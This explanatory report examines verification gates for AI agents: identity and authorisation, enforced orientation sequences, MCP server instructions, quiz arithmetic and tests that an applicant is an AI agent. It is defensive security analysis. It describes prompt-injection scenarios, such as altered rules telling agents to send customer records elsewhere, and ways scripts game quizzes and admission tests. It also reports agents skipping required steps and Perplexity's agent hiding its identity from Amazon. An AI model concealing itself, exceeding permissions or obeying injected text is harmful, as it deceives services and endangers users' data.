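# Verification gates for AI agents: onboarding, registration and authorisation before an agent acts

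## What a gate is and what it can check

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or a database connection. Often another company runs the website or database, and it must decide whether to let the agent in and what to let it do. A gate is a check that must succeed before an agent gets access or one of its actions runs. Sign-up forms and permission pages are gates that predate AI agents by many years. Some services have added gates for agents, which make an agent read a set of rules or pass a test before it may start.

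Suppose a sales manager asks her AI assistant to correct the phone number in one customer's record, which is in an online database the assistant has never connected to. The manager is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. She in turn acts for her employer, which holds the account with the database. The company that runs the assistant, and knows which user it is acting for, is the agent provider.

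The database company sees only a request over the network to change a field, along with whatever credential the agent attached. A credential is something a caller presents to back up a claim about itself, such as a password or an API key, which is a secret string, usually long-lived, that a service issues to identify a caller. The company has to work out everything about the manager, the assistant and the errand from that request and whatever it required beforehand.

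### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. A manager, for example, can prove her identity and still have no right to delete the customer list.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a body that develops sign-in standards), South (2025) says the service has to decide whether this agent may do this thing, for this person or organisation, now. Authentication establishes who is involved, which with an agent means identifying two parties. The service has to recognise the software as the program it claims to be. It also has to recognise the manager and record that she meant to hand over this particular power.

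Credentials vary a good deal in how much of this they establish. Many, including ordinary API keys, are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology says in *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, that API keys do not prove identity, because any person or program that gets hold of one can call the service. Suppose the manager's company obtained a key two years ago and somebody pasted it into the assistant's settings. The update would go through, but the database company would learn only that the caller held a secret it had once issued to this customer, not which employee had asked or that an agent was calling.

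Arrangements like this seem to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Both figures come from another publication, so they are best read as approximate.

### Five questions

A service that wants to know more than whether the caller holds a valid secret can put five questions.

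1. **Which software is this?** The database company wants a name for the calling program that another program could not simply borrow.
2. **On whose authority does it act?** In the example the answer should lead back to the manager and her employer's account.
3. **Is it an AI agent at all?** Some services mean to admit only agents. Others want to keep agents out, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to turn away bots, put the same question with the opposite preference.
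4. **Has it received the rules?** A service may want an agent to have its terms or operating instructions in view before the agent starts.
5. **Is this particular action allowed?** Correcting one phone number may be fine where exporting the whole customer list is not.

Only the question about the particular action is authorisation in the full sense. The question of authority concerns both identity and authorisation, since the service must know who the manager is and that she gave the agent the job. Receipt of the rules establishes neither, because an agent acting for anyone could have an exact copy of them.

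When an agent passes one check, the service learns little about whether it would pass the others, even if the check uses sophisticated technology. Decentralised Identifiers, a standard from the web standards body W3C, let a program carry an identity that does not depend on any one company's sign-in system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that they do not by themselves verify legal authority to act. They also do not ensure that the agent presenting a credential is the one that received it, or that it has not been modified since.

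A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows the gap in practice. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for the user. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Perplexity then chose not to send a user-agent string, a line of text that would have shown Amazon when a customer had switched the agent on. The customer had authorised the agent to shop, but Amazon had not given it permission.

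Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The following March, a federal judge found "strong evidence" of a breach of computer-fraud law and barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's platform, but an appeals court overturned the ban in August (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). The appeals court held, on the record before it, that customers, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers as the statute uses the word. It left that ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

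The holding is narrow because it depended on Comet's design, in which the customer's own browser communicates with Amazon and Perplexity's servers only send the browser directions. It also concerns who counts in law as having accessed Amazon, which doesn't help a shop tell whether a person or a program is choosing the goods when a request arrives. Amazon has continued to turn agents away. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026).

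### Why gates for people fit agents badly

Sign-up for an online service is usually designed for a person using a browser. *How auth.md Standardises Agent Signup* (martyn, 2026), a post for the software company Zuplo, describes a new customer entering an email address, clicking the link that arrives, copying a key and pasting it where the software can find it. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque), written for the hosting company Cloudflare, lists similar obstacles: a permission page that opens in a browser, a dashboard, a token to copy and a prompt for a second proof of identity. An agent can wait for help with these steps if a developer is present, but an agent running in the background stops.

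*Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes how an agent can open a Cloudflare account for a user once a platform where the user has signed in, such as the payments company Stripe, attests to the user's identity. The user must still accept the terms of service.

Removing a step also removes whatever it established. An emailed code shows control of a mailbox, and a service may also have treated it as a sign that a person was present. Once an agent can read the mailbox, the code still shows control of it, but not whether a person is present.

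Sharing a login does more damage. If the manager gives the assistant her password and one-time code, the assistant signs in as her. According to Help Net Security, the login then looks like an ordinary human one, and when something goes wrong the logs show the customer as the one who acted. Help Net Security was covering a product launch by Descope, which sells an alternative, but NIST, which has no product to sell, also says that consumer businesses may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human when the user has shared her credentials. The service lacks a check for delegation. It needs a way to record that the manager gave the authority and that the assistant made the call.

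Consent pages have a different problem. South argues that a person who clicks a button or submits a form gives a clear sign of what they want, which the service can record. Agents work from less explicit material, such as free text, a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a voice command. The manager might write "fix her number, it's in the email she sent on Tuesday". The assistant then has to work out details that no click has settled: which customer the manager means, which of two numbers in the email to use, and whether to overwrite the old number or add a second.

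The email is also a problem because anybody could have written it. It could contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as though it were an instruction from its user. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can redirect an agent this way without changing the underlying model. An agent redirected after passing the gate would still have the same software and credential, but it would be doing a different job. Even without an attacker, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying an agent's identity cannot guarantee how it will behave.

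NIST warns that agents can work far faster than people and may try several routes to a goal, some of them unexpected. A service could slow them by asking the user to approve each step, but people who see too many such requests start to click "allow" without reading. An operator can also run many copies of the same model at once, and Otsuka and colleagues see no way to enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware. Agents can also find new tools and other agents while they work, which, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), makes it impractical to govern their permissions by methods that assume a predefined set of states.

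Sources disagree about how much of the existing machinery can be kept. Otsuka and colleagues hold that identity systems built for people have broken down under the demands of agents and that designers must start again from first principles. NIST sees old failings on a larger scale (shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad permissions) and wants to build on the standards that already address them. South argues that current methods work well when the user is present and the agent stays within one organisation's systems, or when a consumer reaches her own accounts through an AI tool, but fall short when agents work unattended, cross between organisations or pass tasks to one another. The manager's errand is one of the easier cases because the user is at hand and the edit is small. It would be harder if the assistant ran overnight or handed the edit to a second agent at another company.

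### The problem as NIST states it

The official American statement of the problem is a February 2026 draft concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems with industry. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. It says organisations need to understand how to apply identification, authentication and authorisation so that agents are "known, trusted, and properly governed".

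Much of the paper consists of basic questions to the public. It asks what information belongs in an agent's identity, whether that identity should last or change with the task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action. The hardest question may be how to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires, when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions the task will require. The paper also asks how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a human must approve something, and how to limit the harm after a prompt injection has succeeded. None of its questions concerns whether an agent has received a service's rules.

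Booth and colleagues limit the first effort to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over both the agent and the systems it reaches. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though later rounds could cover public-facing or individual agents. This leaves out much of what makes the manager's errand difficult, because her assistant is an external agent to the database company, which has to find out whether to trust it.

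The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST followed it in October 2026 with ten design principles, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST also plans demonstrations in both consumer and enterprise settings.

### The gates along the path

Several kinds of gate could stand between the manager's request and the corrected phone number. Some rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give software access to an account without sharing the password. In OAuth, an authorisation server authenticates the user, records her consent and issues an access token, a credential that works within stated limits and usually expires soon.

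| Gate | What happens in the example | What the service wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation sequence | The assistant reads the database company's rules and answers questions about them | Has it received the rules? |
| Agent-admission test | The assistant solves a challenge meant to stop humans and simple scripts | Is it an AI agent at all? |
| Registration for an API key | The manager or the assistant signs up, and the service issues a key | Which account is calling? |
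| Client identification | The assistant's software identifies itself to the authorisation server | Which software is this? |
| User consent through OAuth | The manager signs in and approves a named permission, such as editing customer records | On whose authority does it act? |
| Registration on another's word | The agent provider vouches that the assistant acts for the manager, or she signs in and confirms it herself | On whose authority does it act? |
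| Per-action check | The assistant proposes the new phone number, and the service allows or refuses that one change | Is this particular action allowed? |

A service would not normally use all of these. An API key, OAuth consent and a provider vouching for the agent are alternative ways to get a credential, and few services need proof that a caller is not human. The order can also vary, except that a per-action check cannot run until the assistant proposes the change. By then the manager may have approved "edit customer records", a permission that covers every record in the database as well as the one phone number. If text in the customer's email has meanwhile redirected the assistant, its token is still valid.

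## Orientation steps an agent must complete before it starts

An orientation sequence is a fixed series of steps, such as reading rules and answering questions, that an agent must finish before starting work. Suppose the database company wants its users to save the old phone number in a notes field whenever they replace one. The manager's assistant has no way of knowing this, but an orientation sequence lets the company show it the rule before it changes the record.

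Some services enforce the orientation sequence with software that blocks every other action until the agent has finished. Others publish the instructions and rely on the agent to read them. The wording can be the same in both cases, and the difference appears only when an agent skips a step.

### How a server enforces the order

An enforced sequence is a state machine, meaning a program that is always at one of a few named stages and changes stage only when a particular event occurs. The server keeps its own record of the stage each agent has reached. For the manager's assistant the stages might look like this:

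| Stage | What the server accepts | What moves the assistant on |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | A request to begin | The server issues a session ID and sends the first page of rules |
| Reading | A request for the next page, with the session ID | The server sends the last page, followed by the questions |
| Answering | A set of answers | The answers match the server's key |
| Cleared | Searches and changes to customer records | The session ends or the company changes its rules, and the assistant starts again |

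If the assistant tries to change the phone number during the reading stage, the server rejects the change and returns an error that identifies the missing step. The assistant also cannot skip to the questions, because the server sends them only after it has sent the last page of rules.

In this design, the server has to rely on its own record of each agent's stage, because an agent may wrongly report that it has finished. The lock also has to cover every tool. If a company puts the check on "update record" but forgets "import records", an agent that hasn't finished the orientation can still change the same phone number through an import. The server also has to tie the session ID to the account that earned it. Otherwise the ID is a bearer credential, and one agent could complete the orientation while another uses the ID.

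### Files an agent may skip

Coding agents, which write and edit software, get much of their guidance from advisory files. Many software projects include AGENTS.md, a plain-text file of instructions for any agent that works on the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects that have one. Services also write such files for visiting agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, puts its sign-up instructions in a file called skill.md, and auth.md files tell agents how to register with a service. These files have no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed them. McMillan (2026) notes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that a missed instruction may therefore go unnoticed unless other software checks for it.

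When an agent connects to a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools and data, the server can send advisory text called server instructions. GitHub (2025) compares this text to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and gives "always use tool A before tool B" as an example. That instruction alone does not block an agent from calling tool B first. The text also may not reach the model. Microsoft (2025) explains that applications may add server instructions to the system prompt, but in September 2025 the engineer who wrote the post knew of only one that did, GitHub Copilot in the code editor VS Code. Support may have spread since.

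Serena, an MCP server that gives coding agents tools for working on large projects, has an advisory onboarding step. Serena's *Memories & Onboarding* describes how an agent new to a project reads the key files and saves what it learns in notes, called memories, for later sessions. Before starting work, the agent is supposed to call a tool that checks for existing memories. Glama's *check_onboarding_performed*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the tool's code. If the tool finds no memories, it returns a message that the agent "should perform onboarding" before proceeding. The code doesn't block other tools, so an agent can ignore the message and continue. The onboarding tool, documented in Glama's *onboarding*, also only returns instructions for the agent to follow.

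The test for completion is also loose, because any memory satisfies it. Serena's developers warn that a model may fail to save its notes, and they advise users to ask the model for them again and review the results. A stricter check would look for the particular notes that onboarding should produce. But people run Serena on their own projects and can switch onboarding off, so any harm from a skipped step falls mostly on them.

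Shopify, which makes software for online shops, seems to have begun enforcing an orientation step that it once only advised. Its MCP server for developers used to have a starting tool whose description, preserved in Glama's *get_started*, began "YOU MUST CALL THIS TOOL FIRST", but apparently nothing stopped an agent from calling another tool instead. A later starting tool issues a conversation ID. Every other Shopify tool fails without that ID, according to the description in Glama's *learn_shopify_api*, and PolicyLayer's *learn_shopify_api* has the same wording in a copy from August 2026. The description does not cover how the server checks the ID. The server needs to look up each ID among those it has issued, because checking only the format would let in agents that had never called the starting tool.

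Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has instead relaxed its requirement. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes a rule that the model must read a file in the current conversation before editing it. The application enforces this by rejecting edits to unread files. The rule once applied to every model, but now only Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models always have to read first. Newer models may edit an unread file if reading it would not have needed the user's permission, and a later release extended this exception to overwriting whole files. The rule has also always been easy to satisfy, because a search command that prints only the matching lines of a single file counts as reading it.

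Claude Code still has a different check on edits, which may be better. An edit replaces one string with another, and it fails if the file doesn't contain the exact old string. A model that is wrong about the file's contents will therefore usually get an error, whether or not it read the file first. The database company could do the same by requiring each update to include the old phone number along with the new one. If the assistant had opened the wrong customer's record, the old number would not match and the update would fail. Overwriting a whole file involves no old string to compare, so the relaxed rule loses more protection in that case.

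### What a pass shows

When the sequence is complete, the database company knows that some program made the right calls in the right order and gave answers that matched the key. The company also wants to know whether the assistant understood the rules and will follow them for the rest of the job, but completing the sequence doesn't prove either.

An agent may not see all the rules even if it fetches the page that contains them. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages usually gives the page and a question to a small, fast model, and the main model gets only the answer. The tool also truncates long pages. Anthropic calls the process "lossy by design". The database company's log could therefore show that the assistant had downloaded the whole rules page, even though the main model had seen only a short summary that left out the notes field. Sending the rules in the reply to a tool call avoids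 this loss, and asking the agent about the most important rules would reveal some other losses.

The company also can't tell from the answers which program produced them. A script with stored answers would get the same marks, and so would a different model from the one that later edits the record.

Engramic, which sells onboarding software for agents, makes the much stronger claim that an agent has "been proven ready" for a task after completing the company's onboarding process. In Engramic's *Agent onboarding*, the agent first lists the gaps in its knowledge, people fill them, and the agent and a person then work through the task together. Watching an agent do the job is better evidence than a quiz, but it is still only one performance, and the company offers no measurements of how agents behave afterwards.

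### The arithmetic of a quiz

If the database company asks five questions with four options each, an agent that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or (1/4)⁵, of getting them all right, which seems low enough to be safe.

An agent can pass a five-question orientation quiz by guessing if the questions stay the same and the server marks each answer. Each question has three wrong options, so an agent that never repeats a mistake makes at most 15 wrong guesses, and 7.5 on average, before it has all five answers. If the agent submits all five answers together and the server marks each one, it will pass by the fourth submission.

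The fixes are to draw fresh questions for each attempt, limit the number of attempts and return only a pass or fail. An agent that sees its total score can guess, change one answer and check whether the score goes up. With three attempts and only a pass or fail returned, a guessing agent's chance of passing is about 3 in 1,024 (0.3%).

The limit on attempts has to apply to something the caller cannot easily replace. If an operator can open a thousand new sessions and guess once in each, the chance that at least one guess passes is about 62%. The company should count attempts against the customer's account instead of the session.

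All of this concerns guessers, and a language model with the rules in front of it has no need to guess. It can look up the answers, and it may well get full marks whatever it does later. Questions that apply a rule to a new case, such as what to do when the notes field is already full, are harder to answer by matching words. A right answer still shows only that the model can apply the rule when somebody asks about it. (Services that want to know whether an AI is answering at all sometimes use timed tests with several rounds, which are a separate kind of gate.)

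### Whether agents follow what they have read

There seems to be no published experiment on orientation gates. Such an experiment would require some agents to pass a gate, give others the same text without one, and compare how well the two groups followed the rules afterwards. The closest evidence comes from studies of instruction files and system prompts, where the model is given the text but does not have to pass a test on it.

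McMillan tested a very simple rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Agents worked on programming tasks, and most had a file with an instruction to begin every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) with a particular one-line comment. The comment appeared in none of the 524 functions in the main comparison group, which had no file, and in 60% to 68% of functions when agents had the file, depending on its length. The instruction clearly changed what agents did, but they still missed a trivial rule about a third of the time. An agent could plausibly answer every quiz question about such a rule correctly and still miss it just as often.

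McMillan found no detectable effect from the length of the file, the position of the rule in it or the number of files. Compliance was about the same even when a second file told agents not to put such comments inside functions (64.1% with that file and 63.7% without). The task mattered much more, with compliance at 84% when agents built a button and 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The reason for this gap is unclear because only one of the five tasks involved changing existing code.

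Other experiments tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents generally followed the files' instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. The files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved. Files the agents generated themselves raised the cost of a task by 20% or more, as agents ran more tests and explored more of the code.

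*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With only 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Khatri estimates that detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take at least 120 tasks. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it in the prompt, a result Khatri treats as exploratory.

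These results are disappointing for a programmer hoping for a more capable agent. They matter less to the database company, which wants the old number saved in the notes field. A file that changes how an agent works could achieve that even if it doesn't make the agent more capable.

The number of rules also affects how well models follow them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models in 4,800 trials on short essays that had to satisfy between 10 and 160 rules at once. In all four formats tested, the share of essays that followed every rule had reached its lowest level by 80 rules.

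A company that makes agents read eighty rules should not expect any agent to follow all eighty, however well it answers the questions.

Agents also follow some kinds of rule better than others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes two studies of an agent that led people through reflective conversations, and compares its behaviour with its system prompt. In the second study, 72% of replies kept to a two-sentence limit, and the scripted ending appeared in 98% of sessions. The agent also offered people validation in roughly a third of its turns, despite an instruction not to. A rule about asking one question at a time seems to have had no effect, since about 40% of turns contained several questions in both studies, and only the first study's prompt included the rule. "Save the old number in the notes field" is closer to the rules that worked than "take care with customer data",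 and the company's software can check afterwards whether the agent did it.

### Whether the rules wear off

An agent may follow the rules just after orientation and stop later in the same session. McMillan found that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function an agent wrote, though the study was not designed to test this and the decline was very uneven. In one type of file on the hardest task, compliance fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. On another task, adding a login system, compliance did not decline overall.

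Research on conversations supports this. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and Robinette and colleagues, who found that compliance fell as conversations grew longer. One suggested explanation is that the system prompt has less influence as other text accumulates. *ContextEcho* (2026) also reports drift in long coding sessions, but it measured changes in the assistant's persona, which is weaker evidence about whether an agent would forget a rule.

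Some apparent goal drift may come from unclear wording. In simulations described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-Mini struggled to stick to its goal when the system prompt did not explicitly require it to use the whole budget, but followed it consistently when the prompt included that requirement. Most other models behaved much the same with either prompt.

This gives the database company a reason not to rely on a single briefing at the start. It could repeat the notes-field rule in the reply whenever an agent opens a customer record, and make clearance expire after a certain number of calls. A per-action check that rejects any update that leaves the old number out of the notes would be better still, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

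### When the instructions themselves are hostile

An orientation sequence requires an agent to read outside text and act on it, which is also how a prompt injection works. If an attacker altered the database company's rules page, an enforced gate would make every new agent read the altered version. The attacker might add a line telling agents to send a copy of each customer record to another address. Applications that put server instructions in the system prompt increase the risk, because models generally give text there more weight than text on an ordinary web page.

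The instructions that Shopify's server gives an agent can change without the user noticing. According to *Shopify Dev MCP Server*, the starting tool fetches the latest instructions from Shopify's website, and the suggested settings install the latest version of the server software. This keeps agents current when Shopify changes its products, but an agent may then read instructions that its user has not reviewed. Pinning the software to one version would not prevent this, because the tool fetches the instructions from the website each time.

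The agent provider can also pin the text by keeping an approved copy with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. The agent then rejects any version with a different fingerprint until somebody has reviewed it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a group of agents in its author's own systems that relied on a catalogue of skills that kept drifting. The author moved the catalogue to a fingerprinted file that stays the same throughout a session and is checked whenever an agent reloads it. This is one person's account rather than a controlled test. Serena makes review easier by storing its memories as plain text beside the project's code, so colleagues can inspect a proposed change before accepting it and undo it later.

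A matching fingerprint shows only that the text is the one somebody approved, and a careless reviewer can approve a hostile line. Pinned text also goes out of date. If the database company renames its notes field, an assistant working from last month's rules will look for a field that no longer exists. The company can number its versions and keep accepting the previous one for a while, so that agent providers have time to review the new one.

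The agent provider can also limit what orientation text can make an agent do. The database company's rules may explain how to change a phone number, but they should not be able to add tasks the manager never requested. If the rules include an instruction to export the whole customer list "for verification", the assistant should stop and ask the manager. The database company cannot check from its side whether the assistant would do this.

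## Tests that an applicant is an AI agent

A script with stored answers can get full marks in an orientation quiz, so a service that wants to admit only AI agents needs a separate test of whether an applicant is one.

A test that an applicant is an AI agent reverses the CAPTCHA, which relies on a task that is easy for people and hard for computers, such as reading distorted letters. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how machine learning defeated text puzzles and then picture puzzles, until products such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 began scoring visitors' behaviour instead. The same progress created tasks that are easy for computers and hard for people. For example, a language model can answer a question about a dense technical report in a few seconds, which is too little time for a person to read it.

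Some services want to keep people out. Moltbook, the social network for agents, loses its point if humans write the posts. Others worry more about scripts. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that many companies now offer MCP connections for agents, and that any ordinary program can use the same connections. A script can send the same junk request thousands of times at almost no cost. The junk takes up the service's storage and processing time, and agents that read it waste tokens. (Tokens in this sense are pieces of text, each about three quarters of an English word, and model companies usually charge by the token. They have nothing to do with access tokens.)

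The database company in the example has little reason to test whether the manager's assistant is an agent. It presumably accepts updates from people and scripts too, and mostly needs to know who authorised each update. It might still use such a test for free trial accounts, because a script could open thousands of them.

### Hashes, sums and scrambled words

Several tests for admitting agents predate the study by Xu and colleagues. ClawCha uses decoding exercises and hash computations, which turn a text into a short code. HumanProof asks for prime numbers, and CaptchAI requires a long search for a suitable hash within a time limit. A person typing the answers would fail all of these tests, but computers have always been good at this kind of work. Xu and colleagues say that a ten-line script could pass the tests in any of the five systems they examined.

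ClawKit's *moltcaptcha*, a directory entry for another of the five, describes its challenges as "trivial for LLMs, nearly impossible for humans even with calculator assistance". That may be true, but it doesn't account for scripts. MoltCaptcha asks for a text that meets both a creative and a numerical condition. If the software checks only the numbers, a script can pass with nonsense. Checking the meaning as well would fix this.

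According to SkillsCat's *moltbook*, a copy of the instructions Moltbook gives to agents, Moltbook hides a new post until its author solves an arithmetic word problem, such as one about a lobster that slows down. The problem has two numbers and one operation, and Moltbook scatters symbols and random capitals through the words. Moltbook claims in the instructions that "only real AI agents with language understanding can pass". An agent has five minutes to answer, or 30 seconds when it creates a new community. Moltbook suspends an account after ten failures in a row, and agents it trusts skip the challenge.

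That claim is too strong. A person can easily read one scrambled sentence in five minutes, and 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, notes that people can pass by hand or with a model's help. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions that break the task into a few fixed steps, which suggests that a conventional program could do it too.

The challenge stops scripts whose owners haven't prepared for it. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, MagnaCapax reports that an account running on fixed scripts, with no code for answering challenges, was suspended for one day.

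A Moltbook challenge may have stopped a real agent. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes eudaemon_0, an account that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, with almost a fifth of the gaps between comments shorter than a second. Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing the challenge, then reinstated it. This looks like a false rejection, although the speed shows only that a program was posting, and that program could have been a script.

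The account had itself described a safer design for "disposable" agents. *Autoreflection* notes that the design's security measures would prevent an agent from answering a challenge that arrives in the platform's content. More generally, an agent that defends against prompt injection by ignoring instructions in what it reads may fail an admission test as a result. A service can reduce the problem by documenting its challenge in advance, so that agent providers can tell their agents to expect it.

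### aCAPTCHA

Xu and colleagues proposed aCAPTCHA in March 2026 as a more rigorous test. They define an agent by three capabilities that a service can check from outside, each scored 0 or 1:

- **Action (x):** it can do something in the setting of the test, such as send a web request.
- **Reasoning (r):** it can understand unfamiliar text and draw conclusions from it.
- **Memory (s):** it can carry information from one round to the next.

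The scores form a capability vector, ⟨x, r, s⟩. An agent scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. A typical script can act and remember but not reason, so it scores ⟨1, 0, 1⟩. People also have all three capabilities, so aCAPTCHA separates them from agents by speed. A capability counts only if the applicant uses it within a time limit, τ, which is ample for an agent but far too short for a person, so a person scores ⟨0, 0, 0⟩.

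The test has three rounds. In each, the server sends a technical narrative and a question with a short answer. The second narrative refers back to the first indirectly, with phrases like "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", and the third refers to both, so an applicant that has forgotten the earlier rounds can't interpret the later ones. The relevant facts are scattered through each narrative, and early conclusions are withdrawn in later paragraphs, which makes keyword searches unreliable. A wrong or late answer ends the session.

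The prototype allowed 15 seconds per round, after subtracting network delay. Xu and colleagues tried it on one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, in 20 sessions. They recorded 47 rounds with a median time of 7.1 seconds and concluded that a production-grade agent completes the test "reliably".

The paper's own figures cast doubt on this. Twenty complete sessions of three rounds each would have had 60 rounds. If the 47 rounds are all that took place, 13 are missing. A session that ends early loses at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions ended early, and Claude Code passed at most 13 of the 20, or 65%. The paper also gives a pass rate of 90%, or 18 of 20, but that figure counts only whether the answers came in time.

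No humans took the test. Xu and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least 148 seconds for a narrative of average length, based on published reading and typing speeds:

682 tokens ÷ 5 per second + 0.35 seconds to decide + 10 tokens ÷ 0.9 per second ≈ 148 seconds

In a simulation of 500 human attempts, the median time was about 250 seconds. A person could finish in under 148 seconds by reading the question first and skimming for the answer, or by copying the answer instead of typing it. But the gap between 15 and 148 seconds is wide enough that few people would pass unaided.

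The researchers didn't test scripts either, but ruled them out by arguing that a script cannot reason. Their formal proof that non-agents fail assumes that anything short of ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ will rarely solve the challenge, which is almost the same as the conclusion.

The prototype also reuses its questions. Xu and colleagues count 540 possible sessions, but these are combinations of only 180 questions, each with a fixed answer. A script that had stored those 180 answers could pass without reasoning. The researchers recommend replacing the narratives regularly. Changing the facts every time would be a stronger fix, because stored answers would no longer work.

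### Proof-of-Agentness

*Proof-of-Agentness*, published in October 2026 by two of the same researchers, adopts this repair but has a more modest goal. Its test is meant to show only that a language model took part in the interaction, whether by interpreting information, choosing an action or writing a response.

The service first prepares a private library of report templates with blanks for names and values. Each template comes with questions, and each question has a small function, f, that computes its answer. To make a challenge, the service draws a random set of facts W, uses them to fill in a template, and calculates the correct answer as f(W). The client receives only the finished report and the question, so it has to recover the facts from the prose. The service then compares the client's answer with the one it calculated.

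In one example, a 624-word laboratory report covers six substances, and the question is which of two receptors had the higher IC50, a measurement used in drug testing. The two values, 0.14 and 8.35, appear in the same paragraph, but they are mixed in with other measurements, and an early remark, later retracted, says that the two receptors behaved alike. The service can check the answer without reading the report because it already has both values.

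Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models, mostly small and fast ones. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly, or 96.5%. Two models got everything right, and the weakest, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, got 85%. Claude Haiku 5.5 left two food-safety questions unanswered because of its safety filter, and the researchers counted these as failures. A service with customers who use Claude would benefit from leaving such topics out of its library.

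On the same test, a rule-based script that picked answers appearing near the question's keywords got 21% right, and another that looked for set patterns linking names to values got 4%. The 21% is more worrying than it looks because that script can try again in a few milliseconds. With ten attempts on fresh questions, it would pass at least once about 91% of the time.

The service can limit attempts or require several correct answers in a row. Assuming that it draws each question independently, the chances are:

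| Correct answers required | Keyword script (21%) | Model of average accuracy (96.5%) | Weakest model (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 96.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 93.1% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 89.9% | 61.4% |

Asking three questions blocks the script almost every time, but it also rejects about one in ten attempts by a typical model and more than a third by the weakest. Xu and Li suggest running simple scripts on each question beforehand and discarding any question the scripts solve. This would probably be better, since it doesn't make the test longer for agents.

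Both scripts were generic. A script written for these templates would presumably do much better, and the library has only 40 templates, so the researchers advise keeping the library secret and replacing it periodically. They didn't try the questions on people. The trial had no time limit, and a patient person could probably read the report and answer unaided, so this version is a test against scripts only.

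### Recognising agents by how they browse

Xu and Li also tried to identify agents without setting them a challenge. They recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site. Twelve people made 72 of them, bots following fixed rules made 432, and agents made 216. Some of the bots used agents' browser tools to pass as agents.

The researchers trained four classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, on 40 features such as window size, scrolling and the time between clicks. Each classifier learned from two shopping tasks and then labelled visits from the third. Average accuracy was 95.8%, and one classifier labelled all 600 test visits correctly. No classifier mistook a human for a program, though there were only 24 human test visits, from four people.

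For an admission gate, the worst mistake is to label a bot as an agent. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four methods, made this mistake 47 times, always on the task of buying wireless mice, where it accepted 39% of the bots. A classifier with an average of 95.8% can therefore do much worse on a task it hasn't seen.

The agents all used models from one OpenAI family, so the classifiers may have learned patterns specific to that family rather than to agents in general. Some of the signals are also easy to fake. Agents waited a median of 3.2 seconds between requests and bots 0.4 seconds, but a bot could imitate an agent by waiting longer. Xu and Li therefore consider timing unreliable, although timing features improved all four classifiers. They describe the study as preliminary and call for a larger one.

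### What a pass costs

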